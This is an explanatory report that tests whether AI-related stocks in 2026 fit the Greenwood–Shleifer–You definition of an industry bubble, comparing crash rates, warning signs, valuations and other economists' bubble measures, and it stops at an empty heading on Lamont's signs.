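Of the 40 run-ups in American industries that Greenwood and colleagues found, 21 crashed within two years. The chance of a crash for any American industry in any two-year period was 14%. AI stocks in 2026 shared some features with the run-ups that crashed, most clearly a very expensive overall stock market. Most of the paper's other warning signs seem to have no published 2026 reading.

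### Crash rates and average returns

Crashes were more common after bigger rises. The table shows the number of run-ups at five thresholds. To be counted at a threshold, an industry had to reach it in both its raw return and its return net of the market.

| Run-up threshold | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Average net-of-market return over the next two years | International run-ups | Share that crashed |
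|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 51 | 67% |
| None (any industry, any two years) | | 14% | 4% | | 24% |

Fama was right about average returns. In the two years after a 100% run-up, industries and the whole market both returned 0% on average. The industries trailed Treasury bills by 10 percentage points, but with so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Returns were worse after rises of 125% or more, though only 21 run-ups were that large.

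The average of zero combines two very different groups. The 19 industries that did not crash gained 46% over the two years, 31 points more than the market. The 21 that crashed lost 42%, although on average they first rose another 30%. Four of these 21 never rose above their level on the identification date, whereas computer hardware kept rising for 17 months. Industries lost an average of 41% in the first year in the nine cases where the crash began within three months, and gained an average of 22% in the other twelve.

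The same industry can rise after one run-up and fall after another. Software gained 128% in the two years after August 1978 and 42% in the two years after October 1992, but lost 36% after March 1999. In an NPR interview excerpted in Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Greenwood said that markets often get excited for good reason.

Volatility doesn't fully explain why industries crash more often after doubling. If it did, large gains should also have become more common after larger run-ups, and they didn't. After a 100% run-up, 18% of industries beat Treasury bills by at least 40 percentage points over the next two years, compared with 20% after a 50% run-up. Greenwood and colleagues also found that, among industries with similar volatility, those with a run-up crashed more often.

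The crash rates are imprecise. If the run-ups were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 37% to 68% for the 53% rate (21 crashes in 40 run-ups) and about 52% to 96% for the 80% rate (12 in 15). The real uncertainty is larger because run-ups come in clusters. Judging by their dates, the 21 crashes belong to only about eight episodes, with four industries in the 1928–29 episode and five in the 1999–2000 one. All three industries that qualified in October 1992 avoided a crash. AI segments that qualified at the same time would probably also crash or survive together.

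Some industries don't crash even in the group with the highest crash rate. American chip stocks were almost 200 percentage points ahead of the market in June 2024, which puts them in the 150% group, but they apparently did not crash in the next two years.

### The dot-com industries

Commentators on AI most often compare it to the late 1990s. All four technology industries on the paper's list crashed, but some qualified as run-ups much closer to their peaks than others.

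| Industry | Identification date | Months to peak | Further rise to peak | Return after two years | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | 17 | 113% | −32% | 68% |
| Computer software | March 1999 | 11 | 59% | −36% | 60% |
| Electronic equipment, including chips | December 1999 | 3 | 31% | −56% | 75% |
| Measuring and control equipment | February 2000 | 0 | 0% | −65% | 61% |

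Hardware stocks doubled again after they qualified, but two years after qualifying they were a third below their price at that point. Chip stocks peaked much sooner after qualifying, and their 75% drawdown ties for the deepest on the American list.

The last row contains an error. The identification date counts as a possible high, so an industry that has lost 65% since then must have a drawdown of at least 65%. Steel, which qualified in August 2000, has the same error. Correcting both would raise the average drawdown by less than half a percentage point.

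### Run-ups outside the United States

Greenwood and colleagues repeated their analysis on foreign stock markets and found 107 run-ups in 31 countries between 1987 and 2012. Of these, 53 crashed, nearly the same proportion as in the United States. The sectors that crashed rose another 38% over about four months and then had an average drawdown of 65%. The others gained an average of 51% in two years. Returns net of the local market again averaged zero.

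However, a run-up was a weaker sign of a coming crash abroad than in the United States. Foreign sectors crashed in 24% of all two-year periods, so a run-up roughly doubled their risk, whereas it almost quadrupled the risk for American sectors. The foreign sample also isn't fully independent evidence, because about 88% of its data come from 1996 or later, and many countries had the same technology boom in the late 1990s and the same commodity boom in 2007.

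South Korea and Taiwan, which matter most for AI hardware, contribute only seven run-ups. Three of South Korea's five crashed, with an average drawdown of 59%, and both of Taiwan's crashed, with an average drawdown of 46%. Yardeni (2026), in *GLOBAL MARKET CALL*, reports that Taiwanese shares lost 23.2% in dollars in the week before November 22, 2026, and South Korean shares lost 13.7%. Yardeni saw the selloff as a buying opportunity, partly because Korean prices implied a collapse in profits that analysts did not expect.

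### How much further a crashing industry fell

Investors tempted to buy after a 40% fall may want to know how much worse it usually got. Among the 21 American crashes, the largest drawdown averaged 60%. An industry that peaked at 100 therefore stood at 60 when it crossed the crash threshold and at 40 at its low:

Further loss = 1 − (1 − largest drawdown) ÷ (1 − 40%) = 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 33%

An investor who bought after a 40% fall from the peak would have lost another third by the low, though the loss varied widely. Tobacco stocks in the early 1960s fell only 44% from their peak, so the investor would have lost another 7%. Chip stocks in the 2000 crash fell 75%, which means a further loss of 58%. The average foreign drawdown of 65% implies a further loss of 42%.

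Few people sell at the exact low, so the buyer's return at the end of the two-year window also matters. It can be calculated from the paper's table, which gives each industry's rise to its peak and its return after two years. On average, someone who bought after a 40% fall was down about 26% by then. The buyer lost money in 18 of the 21 cases and roughly broke even in the other three (cars in 1930, steel in 1939, and oil and gas in 1982).

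These are rough averages from a small number of overlapping cases, with two opposing biases. Most of the crashes included a monthly loss of at least 20%, so an industry could go from minus 30% to minus 50% between one month-end and the next. A buyer who waited for the month-end figure would have paid less than the calculation assumes. But the table also excludes anything that happened after the window closed. For industries that qualified in 1929, the window closed in 1931, and the American stock market did not hit bottom until 1932.

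A crash did not usually wipe out the whole boom. The industries that crashed had risen an average of 172% by the identification date, and at their low they were still roughly 40% above their starting level, based on the averages. Yale News' *Over the (very) long run, stock bubbles are rare* reports that William Goetzmann and co-authors found a similar pattern in whole markets, which rarely give back all their gains after a boom.

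For chip stocks in late 2026, the run-ups that nearly crashed may be more relevant than those that did crash. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index ended November about 33% below its level at the end of June. In the 19 American run-ups that did not crash, the average maximum drawdown was 20%, and the largest, in textiles after 1946, was 32%. So every industry on the list that fell by a third within two years ended up losing at least 40%.

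That precedent is unfavorable for chip stocks, but it applies only if they have an open window. Going from a 33% drawdown to a 40% one takes a further loss of only about 10%. A sector in Spain fell 38% and one in Greece fell almost exactly 40%, both also just short of counting as a crash. If the chip index crashed and its drawdown matched the American average, it would bottom out near 5,700, about 39% below its December 4 close.

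### What set the crashes apart

An investor who knew in advance which 21 of the 40 run-ups would crash would have had a large advantage. Greenwood and colleagues therefore compared those 21 with the 19 that didn't crash, as of the identification date. They used measures that earlier writers on bubbles had suggested and one of their own, acceleration.

| Sign | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that did not | All industries, all months |
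|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 123 points | 90 points | |
| One-year change in volatility rank | +9 percentiles | −3 percentiles | 0 |
| Companies issuing shares | 34% | 22% | 25% |
| Younger companies' lead over older ones | +5 points | −2 points | 0 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| CAPE of the whole market | 25.5 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Turnover rank | 67th percentile | 70th percentile | 55th percentile |
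| Sales growth | 29% | 23% | 20% |

Turnover, the proportion of an industry's shares that change hands, did not help predict which industries would crash. It was unusually high in both groups, and slightly higher in the industries that did not crash. This was surprising because frantic trading is one of the best-known features of the dot-com boom.

Sales growth also didn't distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, since nearly all of them were growing fast. (The paper describes its sales figures as percentile ranks, but the American ones average 20% across all industries, so they are probably growth rates.) Revenue was soaring in many of the industries that crashed, so the soaring revenue of AI companies, a common defense of their stocks in 2026, doesn't rule out a crash.

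### Acceleration and volatility

Acceleration measures how much of the rise came late:

Acceleration = two-year return − return in the first of the two years

Suppose an index goes from 100 to 130 in the first year and to 260 in the second. Its two-year return is 160% and its first-year return is 30%, so its acceleration is 130 percentage points. If it had reached 180 after the first year and still ended at 260, its acceleration would be 80 percentage points.

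A weakness of the acceleration measure is that bigger rises tend to score higher whatever their shape. The run-ups that crashed were bigger, averaging 172% against 141% for the others. The second year supplied about 71% of the total rise in the run-ups that crashed and 64% in the rest, a much smaller difference than in the acceleration scores. Acceleration may therefore be linked to crashes partly because larger run-ups crash more often.

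Much of the rise in chip stocks came very late in their run. The Philadelphia index roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, gaining about 7,100 points. If it had risen 20% over the previous 18 months and was higher at the end of 2025 than in the middle of that year, its acceleration at the end of June was at least 120 percentage points. That is close to the average for run-ups that crashed. The value-weighted figure was probably lower, because Nvidia took little part in the 2026 surge.

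To measure an industry's volatility, the economists rank each stock against all other American stocks by how much its price moves from day to day, then average the ranks across the industry, weighted by market value. In the United States, run-ups that crashed and those that didn't both ranked near the middle, but they differed in how much their rank had changed over the previous year. Abroad, the level of volatility was the strongest sign of all, at the 58th percentile for run-ups that crashed and the 42nd for the rest.

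Nobody appears to have published such a ranking for AI stocks. Anecdotal evidence suggests that volatility has risen. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Owen Lamont as writing that "the beast of volatility has awakened", and that dispersion, the gap between the best and worst stocks, had also widened. But the ranking rises only if AI stocks become more volatile relative to other stocks, so a market-wide increase in volatility wouldn't raise it. The chip index's violent swings in November don't count either, because the sign has to appear before the crash to be useful as a warning.

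### Share sales

Companies like to sell shares when they think the price is high. The paper's measure of this is the percentage of companies in an industry that went public in the past year or increased their share count by at least 5%. It was 48% among software companies in March 1999.

Share sales in 2026 were very large by value. Companies issued $389 billion of new equity in the first quarter, more than in any quarter since 1996 except one in early 2021, according to Federal Reserve data in Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* (2026). Lamont counted net issuance (new shares minus buybacks) of $2.4 trillion in the year to November 12, according to Lichtenberg. That figure is misleading because $2.2 trillion of it is SpaceX, which Lamont's method counts at its full market value even though the company had planned to offer only about 4% of its stock.

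Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the value of the American market. That is still a reversal from the year before, when companies bought back a net $69 billion. It also fits a JPMorgan forecast of roughly $200 billion for 2026, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $1.2 Trillion Stock Shock Coming in 2027* (2026). Even with SpaceX, Lamont's total is 3.1% of market value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021.

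Unlike these totals, the paper's measure counts companies rather than dollars, so SpaceX adds no more to it than the smallest new listing would. The difference matters in 2026 because so few companies did the selling. By Lamont's count, the Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, more than the whole market did without SpaceX. All other companies, excluding SpaceX, therefore seem to have bought back a net $84 billion or so. Even for the seven, $276 billion is a small percentage of their combined value, so most of them probably did not reach the 5% cutoff. Lamont was still waiting for a wave of smaller listings like that of 2021.

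More shares will reach investors in 2027, but many of them won't count either. Goldman Sachs strategists, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that large companies that list less than 10% of their shares typically have about 46% in public hands a year later. They estimated this would bring roughly $1 trillion of stock to the market by 2027. Most of it would come from early investors and employees selling existing shares, which leaves the share count unchanged.

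### Gains among younger companies

A boom is more likely to end in a crash when the newest companies' stocks rise the most. To measure how much newer companies outperform, Greenwood and colleagues take an industry's average return over a year, counting every company equally, and subtract an average that gives older companies more weight. A positive result means younger companies did better.

In the American data, the industries that crashed consisted of somewhat older companies than those that survived, contrary to what the economists had expected. Abroad, the industries that crashed had younger companies, as expected.

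The evidence for 2026 is mixed. SanDisk, a recent listing, was one of the biggest winners in the first half of the year, but so was Micron, which has been listed since the 1980s. CoreWeave, another recent listing, lost value in 2026. A proper test would require the return and listing date of every company in the industry.

### Valuation

The book-to-market ratio is a company's value in its own accounts divided by its stock market value, so a low ratio means expensive shares. Industries that went on to crash had a ratio of about 0.29, or 3.4 times book value, while the others traded at 2.3 times. Leading AI companies are far more expensive than either group. Nvidia was worth $5.1 trillion in mid-2026, so it would need about $1.5 trillion of book value to reach a ratio of 0.29, many times what its accounts show. The comparison makes modern technology companies look somewhat more expensive than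 they are, because accounts leave out much of their research spending but include all of a 1920s carmaker's factories.

CAPE is the only sign with a clear published reading for 2026, and it is extreme. It was 39 in June, higher than in about 99% of its history (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Leger (2026) reports in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* that it had reached 40.3 by September 9, approaching the record of 44.2 from December 1999. CAPE averaged 25.5 in run-ups that crashed. After the S&P 500's fall of about 12%, it would still be around 35.

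There is good reason not to read this as a forecast. CAPE has been high for a long time, averaging 32.6 over the past ten years, so by the paper's standard, a typical month in that period resembled the months before a crash.

The American evidence for CAPE also comes largely from one boom. CAPE was above 40 on the identification dates of all five industries that qualified in 1999 and 2000 and then crashed. It averaged at most 21 for the other 16 crashes, hardly different from the 19.1 average for run-ups that did not crash. The foreign data offer some support, with a larger gap of 30.9 against 20.0, but they include the same boom in other countries.

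Leger argues that valuations are weak predictors of returns over the next one to five years, a range that includes the test's two-year window. His CAPE model predicts poor returns for the S&P 500, 1.3% a year, but that forecast covers 16 years.

Other valuation measures were less alarming by November. The S&P 500 cost 17.7 times the next year's expected profits on November 5, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to figures from Charlie Bilello that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced. Profit estimates had risen 34% in 2026, while prices had risen 7%. CAPE averages profits over ten years, so a sudden jump barely changes it. The ratio based on expected profits is a better guide than CAPE only if the new profits last. Central banks had been more worried earlier in the year. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) put the S&P 500's price-earnings ratio in the upper part of its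 historical range in April. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described valuations as more stretched on some measures and attributed part of the rise to a narrow set of AI-related companies.

The results for the market's recent return are similar to those for CAPE. The whole market had gained about 58% in the two years before the run-ups that crashed and about 30% before the others, calculated by subtracting the net-of-market returns in the paper's table from the raw ones. In 2026 the American market's two-year return was nearly 40% at its October peak, which is between those two figures.

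### Testing eleven signs at once

Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven signs on only 40 run-ups. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless sign has a 1 in 20 chance of looking useful. With eleven independent useless signs, the chance that at least one looks useful is 43%.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, each sign has to be significant at the 0.9% level. The paper is inconsistent about which signs meet this threshold in the American data. One passage lists only acceleration, while another adds the change in volatility and the lead of younger companies. The passages seem to differ because the first uses a two-sided test, which allows for a sign pointing either way, while the second uses a one-sided test, which counts only the expected direction and is therefore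 easier to pass.

The economists prefer a gentler method, Benjamini and Hochberg's, which limits the expected proportion of false discoveries. It ranks the signs from the smallest p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) to the largest. Each p-value then has its own limit:

Limit = 10% × rank ÷ 11

The method finds the lowest-ranked sign that is still within its limit and accepts that sign and every one above it.

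| Sign | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Change in volatility | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Younger companies' lead | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Share issuance | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| CAPE | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Level of volatility | 32.3% | 6.4% |

Six signs pass, and on average fewer than one of them should be a fluke. The p-values are one-sided, which is defensible because the economists fixed the expected direction of each sign and published the failures along with the successes. If the p-values are doubled to give a two-sided test, four signs still pass, but CAPE and the book-to-market ratio fail. Those two are therefore the least secure of the six, and one of them has the most striking reading in 2026.

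Spotting a likely crash is also easier than beating the market. After the false-discovery correction, five of the same signs predict an industry's raw American returns over the next two years, but none predicts returns net of the market. Industry crashes tend to coincide with weak markets, so an investor who acted on the signs did better by moving into Treasury bills than into other stocks. Selling paid off over two years, but coming out ahead over one year was almost impossible because prices so often kept rising after the signs appeared. The two-year result also makes the strategy look better than it was, since an investor in 1929 or 1999 could not have known which signs would work.

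## Whether passing the test shows there was a bubble

An industry that passes the test has risen very fast and then fallen very far. This makes it more likely that its shares were overpriced at the peak, but doesn't prove it, because the test uses only prices, with no estimate of what the companies were worth. So far only individual AI companies, such as Oracle, have clearly met both conditions, though American chip stocks came close in November 2026. Economists who used other methods disagreed about whether AI was in a bubble.

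### How much a crash proves

Greenwood and colleagues call an industry that has just met the run-up condition a "potential bubble", and they found that 21 of 40 such industries went on to crash. A commentator who says after a crash that a bubble has burst is claiming that the industry was overpriced, not predicting a crash. The paper doesn't estimate how many of the 21 industries were overpriced.

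Some of the episodes that passed the test may not have been bubbles. Even if an industry's shares always cost exactly what they were worth, given what investors knew, news would still move the price up and down at random, and sometimes several pieces of bad news would come close together. The table shows roughly how often such an industry's shares would fall 40% from a high within two years, using month-end prices.

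| Annual volatility | Chance of a 40% fall |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% |

(The estimates assume normally distributed monthly changes in the logarithm of the price, with no trend.)

Volatility can't be the whole story, because Greenwood and colleagues found that industries with a run-up crashed more often than equally volatile industries without one. But it makes a single crash hard to interpret. Suppose that 75% of overpriced booms crash within two years, that 30% of fairly priced booms do too, and that half of all booms are overpriced. The overall crash rate is then about 53%, as in the paper, and

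Probability of a bubble after a crash = (50% × 75%) ÷ (50% × 75% + 50% × 30%) = 71%

If there is no crash, the probability drops to 26%. The result also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A skeptic who thought only 10% of booms were overpriced would put the probability at 22% after a crash, which is unlikely to convince Fama. The 75% and 30% are invented, and nobody can measure the real figures without first deciding which booms were bubbles.

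Greenwood, Shleifer and You say in a footnote that bubbles are "not a particularly fertile field" for testing whether markets are efficient. They recommend looking instead for violations of the law of one price, the principle that identical assets should cost the same. For example, a closed-end fund's shares can trade for more or less than the stocks it owns. The fund and its stocks have the same underlying value, so a gap between the two prices suggests a mistake without anyone having to estimate that value.

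Greenwood, Shleifer and You claim that investors can identify bubbles in advance, but that claim relies on the warning signs, which a verdict based only on the two thresholds leaves out.

### The case for the thresholds

Using the thresholds to conclude that a bubble has burst is still defensible. They pick out most of the episodes that historians call bubbles, and Greenwood, Shleifer and You chose them years before the AI boom, so nobody could have adjusted them to make AI stocks pass or fail.

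The second point is stronger than the first. The match with history is partly circular, because Greenwood, Shleifer and You chose the 40% threshold with known episodes in mind, and historians rarely call a boom a bubble unless a crash follows. Goetzmann and colleagues make the same point about how people use the word "bubble".

The match also has gaps. Fama's Nobel lecture mentioned two supposed bubbles, the dot-com boom and the real estate boom of the 2000s, and the test missed the collapse of home builders after the second. Construction, the industry that includes home builders, met the run-up condition in October 2003 and gained 68% over the next two years, so the paper lists it among the industries that did not crash. The housing bust came after that two-year window had closed, and construction doesn't appear on the list again.

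Other industries passed for reasons that may have had little to do with overpricing. Tobacco stocks qualified in November 1961 and then fell 44%. In March 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London published a report linking smoking to lung cancer, which gave investors good reason to expect lower sales. Coal companies qualified in June 2008, just before the worst of the global financial crisis. Coal prices had soared and may well have been too high, but the crisis would have hurt coal stocks in any case.

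Another definition of a burst bubble is a large rise followed by a large fall. Goetzmann and colleagues use a definition like this because it doesn't require a valuation model. Passing the test then proves that there was a bubble, but only because of how the word is defined. It doesn't prove that investors were irrational or that companies wasted money. Baker, who welcomed the November selloff, considers waste the main harm because bubbles send money "to the wrong places". Price data alone can't show whether the money spent on AI data centers was wasted.

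### Whether bad news could explain a 40% fall

A share is worth whatever its future profits are worth today, so small changes in long-term expectations can have large effects on its price. If payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate forever, the standard formula is:

Fair price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will pay $3 next year, investors require a return of 8%, and they expect payouts to grow by 5% a year. The fair price is 3 ÷ 0.03, or $100. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, the fair price becomes 3 ÷ 0.05, or $60, a fall of 40% with no change in next year's payout.

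A permanent cut of two percentage points in the growth forecast is a big change, since it lowers the payout expected ten years later by about 17%. But the price also falls to $60 if higher interest rates raise the required return to 9% and the growth forecast drops to 4%. According to Lichtenberg, Owen Lamont said that real long-term interest rates had risen by about one percentage point in 2026, which he thought strengthened the case that stocks were overvalued. In this example, a one-point rise in the required return alone lowers the fair price by 25%.

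Investors can also reasonably change their minds about who will win. Suppose an AI company's shares will be worth $200 if it keeps a lasting monopoly and nothing if competitors take its customers. An investor who thinks a monopoly is 75% likely should pay $150. If new evidence cuts that chance to 45%, the shares are worth $90, again 40% less. Greenwood and colleagues cite work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi that explains some apparent bubbles through learning about a new technology and changes in the reward that investors demand for risk. Under this explanation, prices can rise and fall as they would in a bubble even if every investor is rational.

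Besides higher interest rates, AI companies faced slower revenue growth and competition from cheap Chinese models in 2026, and Nvidia had legal and management troubles. This bad news alone could explain a 40% fall, but two things suggest that it was not the full explanation.

One reason to suspect a bubble is that much of the news behind the fall was old, although the slowdown in revenue was more recent. Critics had been saying for months that AI was too cheap to produce enormous profits. If they were right, investors could have lowered their forecasts gradually. The sudden fall is consistent with investors having ignored these warnings.

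The other is how sharply prices moved in both directions. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose 14% on the day Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia and lost most of that gain the next day. In the formula above, a 14% rise requires almost 0.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, forever. It is hard to believe that one chief executive could add that much growth to the whole industry, even one who had arranged financing for many of Nvidia's customers. But wild swings show only that prices were unreliable, and unreliable prices can be too low as well as too high.

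China's AI selloff shows how difficult it is to separate the two explanations. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, notes that China's AI index fell 40% while Chinese models were gaining world market share, so the cause was apparently not a lack of users. Baker concludes that investors had begun to doubt whether the companies would earn enough to justify their share prices. But if the companies were winning users by charging very little, investors may have learned something new about profits, and the earlier share prices were reasonable guesses that turned out wrong.

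### What rising profits show

The most common argument against calling November's fall a burst bubble was that business was still booming, so the selloff had made good companies cheaper. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, and analysts had raised their forecasts for the S&P 500's profits much faster than share prices had risen.

One year's profits are only a small part of what a share is worth. In the $100 example, next year's payout is $3, so doubling it for a single year would justify a price only about $3 higher. A lasting doubling would justify a much larger increase. Rising profits are therefore good evidence against a bubble only if there is reason to think they will continue. The dot-com industries also had fast-growing sales before they crashed.

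Nvidia's revenue can double while its customers lose money, because that revenue is their spending and can grow as long as someone keeps financing them. For the boom to last, the companies that buy or rent Nvidia's chips eventually have to earn enough from AI to pay for them.

Krugman doubts that they will. He says he doesn't understand the technology or the market well enough to forecast AI revenue, so he starts with the Buffett indicator, the total value of American stocks divided by GDP. At the end of September, just before the selloff, it was well above its dot-com peak. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the indicator's rise in recent years.

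He then considers what could justify such a high value. AI might make the economy grow much faster, but American productivity growth was only slightly above its 20-year average. Or it might shift income from workers to the owners of capital, which would raise profits even without faster growth. Krugman grants both possibilities for the sake of argument. His main objection is that today's AI companies may not collect those profits, because they face growing competition, including from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He writes that investors had valued these companies as future Microsofts, but that the companies might turn out like WorldCom, the telecommunications company that went bankrupt after the dot-com boom.

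The last step is the most persuasive, because a technology can be very useful and still make little money for the companies that sell it. The Buffett indicator is weaker evidence, because large American companies earn much of their profit abroad, while GDP counts only domestic production. It also covers the whole market, so it can't show which AI stocks were overpriced or by how much.

Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, estimates how much text an AI company would have to sell to take in $500 billion a year. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of a word. The most advanced American models cost as much as $40 per million tokens of output, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell basic models for 50 cents per million. At 50 cents, the company would have to sell a quintillion tokens (a one followed by 18 zeros) a year. Baker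 calculates that this equals 75 trillion twenty-page papers, or about 25 a day for every person on Earth.

Baker (2026) estimates in *On the Money* that OpenAI and Anthropic need at least $1 trillion in annual revenue to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion. They have promised to rent so much computing power that their revenue has to keep growing very fast for the rest of the decade, but growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter. If they can't pay, listed companies such as Oracle will be hurt too.

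Baker's arithmetic is right, but papers are a misleading unit. AI agents produce huge amounts of code and working notes that nobody reads, so demand for tokens isn't limited by how much people can read. The result also depends on the price. At an average of $10 per million tokens, the company would need to sell 95% fewer tokens. His claim that almost nobody has a use for the most advanced models is probably too strong, since OpenAI alone was taking in about $50 billion a year by late November. But that is far below $1 trillion, and OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months.

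Data from 2026 can't settle the argument for either side, because the argument is about profits in the 2030s. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the alternative to a bubble as a market pricing a durable general-purpose technology. Either can produce high prices and fast-growing revenue in the early years. Krugman and Baker give good reasons to think prices had outrun plausible profits, but their case is a forecast, and the fall in share prices doesn't confirm it. In *The Chips Are Down*, a talk about an earlier drop in chip stocks, Krugman himself cautioned against reading too much into stock market moves.

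Arguments based on profits are also little help in predicting when prices will fall. The blog econjared reported in *Updating our AI bubble call* that the stock market had risen 10% since its first warning of an AI bubble, and AI stocks roughly 25%. Its view of the fundamentals hadn't changed, except that the gap between AI spending and profits had widened. Similarly, Robert Shiller drew attention to high American stock prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell.

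### Whether booms give back their gains

William Goetzmann of Yale has a stricter definition than the short version of the test. He and his co-authors count a boom as a bubble only if the crash that follows wipes out the whole gain. A doubling followed by a 40% fall doesn't qualify, because investors who bought at the start are still 20% ahead. It takes a 50% fall to reverse a doubling, and a larger one to reverse a larger rise:

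Fall needed = rise ÷ (1 + rise)

After a 157% rise, the average for Greenwood and colleagues' run-ups, prices have to fall 61% to return to where they started. The average crash on their list would fail this test because it left the industry well above its pre-boom level.

Goetzmann and colleagues counted bubbles using a monthly index of 100 large American stocks, excluding dividends, from 1792 to 2024. The table shows what happened in the five years after the market rose sharply over three years.

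| Three-year gain | Cases | Gained as much again | Lost the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% or more | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% or more | 65 | 7 | 10 |

Bubbles in this sense are very rare. Full reversals of a doubling account for only 10 of about 2,700 months. The economists say that another boom was more likely than a full reversal at every threshold, but after a doubling they counted 10 full reversals and 7 further booms. Neither number means much, because the cases overlap. The same boom may meet the threshold in many consecutive months, so a single crash can be counted several times.

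In an earlier study of stock markets around the world, Goetzmann found that a market that had doubled in a year had a 4.2% chance of falling by half and a more than 8% chance of doubling again, according to ai-CIO's *Fear Not the Bubble, Academic Says*. The 4.2% figure isn't comparable with the crash rate of about one half for American industries, because a whole market is less volatile than one industry and a fall of 50% is rarer than one of 40%.

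Goetzmann and colleagues also looked at what happened after an industry's stock prices doubled within 12 months. Large losses became more common in the next year, but so did large gains. This conflicts with Greenwood and colleagues' finding that large gains did not become more common after bigger run-ups. A boom may mainly be a sign of high volatility if both extremes become more likely, whereas overpricing is a better explanation if only crashes do. The two teams measured booms over different periods, which might explain some of the difference.

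By Goetzmann's standard, chip stocks had not been through a bubble in 2026. The Philadelphia index roughly doubled in the first half of the year and had lost 82% of that gain by November 20. After a rebound, it ended the month with 69% of the gain lost. To fall by half from its June record, the index would have to drop to about 7,300, 22% below its December 4 close.

Oracle came much closer to a full reversal. On November 20 its shares closed only 88 cents above their December 2023 low, where the rise had begun. But even a full reversal would show only that the gain didn't last. Oracle's prospects might really have been better in September 2025 than a year later.

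### Bubble patterns in single companies

Martin Wells and Abir Sarkar of Cornell University look for bubbles in how prices move from day to day. Their statistical method allows for changes in volatility, distinguishes short bursts of volatility from sustained bubble-like behavior, and dates the start and end of each bubble. They applied it to daily prices from 2020 to April 2026 for large technology companies, chip and infrastructure firms, and cryptocurrencies.

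A Cornell study found that the AI sector as a whole was not in a bubble but that some companies showed signs of one, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Cornell study finds bubble signs in some AI stocks* (2026). The evidence was strong for Alphabet, which had gained more than 70% in a year while the Nasdaq Composite gained about 20%. The study also found that nearly all chip companies entered a bubble after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Those bubbles later collapsed, though exuberance returned in some cases.

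Alphabet did fall in the autumn, to roughly 39% below its record by November 20. That is encouraging for the method, but one success is weak evidence. Oracle and Intel fell further, and the researchers did not present their findings as a forecast of any particular fall. The finding about the whole sector is also out of date, since the data don't cover the last months of the chip boom or any of the selloff.

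The Cornell results for chips are harder to reconcile with the Greenwood–Shleifer–You test. Chip stocks qualified as a run-up by June 2024 and apparently didn't crash in the next two years, but Wells and Sarkar found bubbles that had already collapsed. The results may differ because their method examines each company separately, so large gains at a few companies can't mask falls at others. Bubble-like growth can also end without a 40% loss. Chip stocks still set records in June 2026, so the end of one of these bubbles was not a reliable signal to stay out of the industry.

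### The press index

According to Wilkins, the London Business School and Cambridge economists who produced the 97% estimate used a language model to read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist* and score the approximately 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) reports that the articles date from 1843 to 2013 and that the economists then extended the index to September 2026.

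Three statistical models turn the scores into a probability. A dynamic factor model, which estimates the common movement behind many separate indicators, gave the most pessimistic reading, 97%, and the other two gave about 40%. All three readings were high by historical standards, but that is a very wide range for models that use the same articles.

On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but a crash followed only 5.7% of the time. The economists therefore look for unusually strong warnings. According to Sputnik, a crash followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%. The two lower estimates for 2026 are at the edge of that range.

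The team also compared the index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries. The index gave a correct signal in 74% of bubble periods and reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11%, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The share of warnings that are correct can be lower than 74%, because it also depends on how common bubbles are and how often the index gives false alarms. Suppose bubbles are under way in 10% of all periods, and the index gives a false alarm in 10% of the other periods. For every 100 periods, it would then give an average of 7.4 correct warnings and 9 false ones, so 45% of its warnings would be correct.

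Another risk is hindsight. A language model has probably learned about the crashes of 1929 and 2000 from its training data, so it might rate articles from just before them as more alarming than readers found them at the time. That would make the index look better at detecting past bubbles than it is at detecting new ones.

The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, points out that none of the three estimates is the probability of an imminent crash. The title of London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), goes further than the index can support. But the 97% estimate is for September, before American indexes peaked, so unlike the verdicts that commentators gave in November, it can't simply reflect the size of the fall.

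### Lamont's four signs

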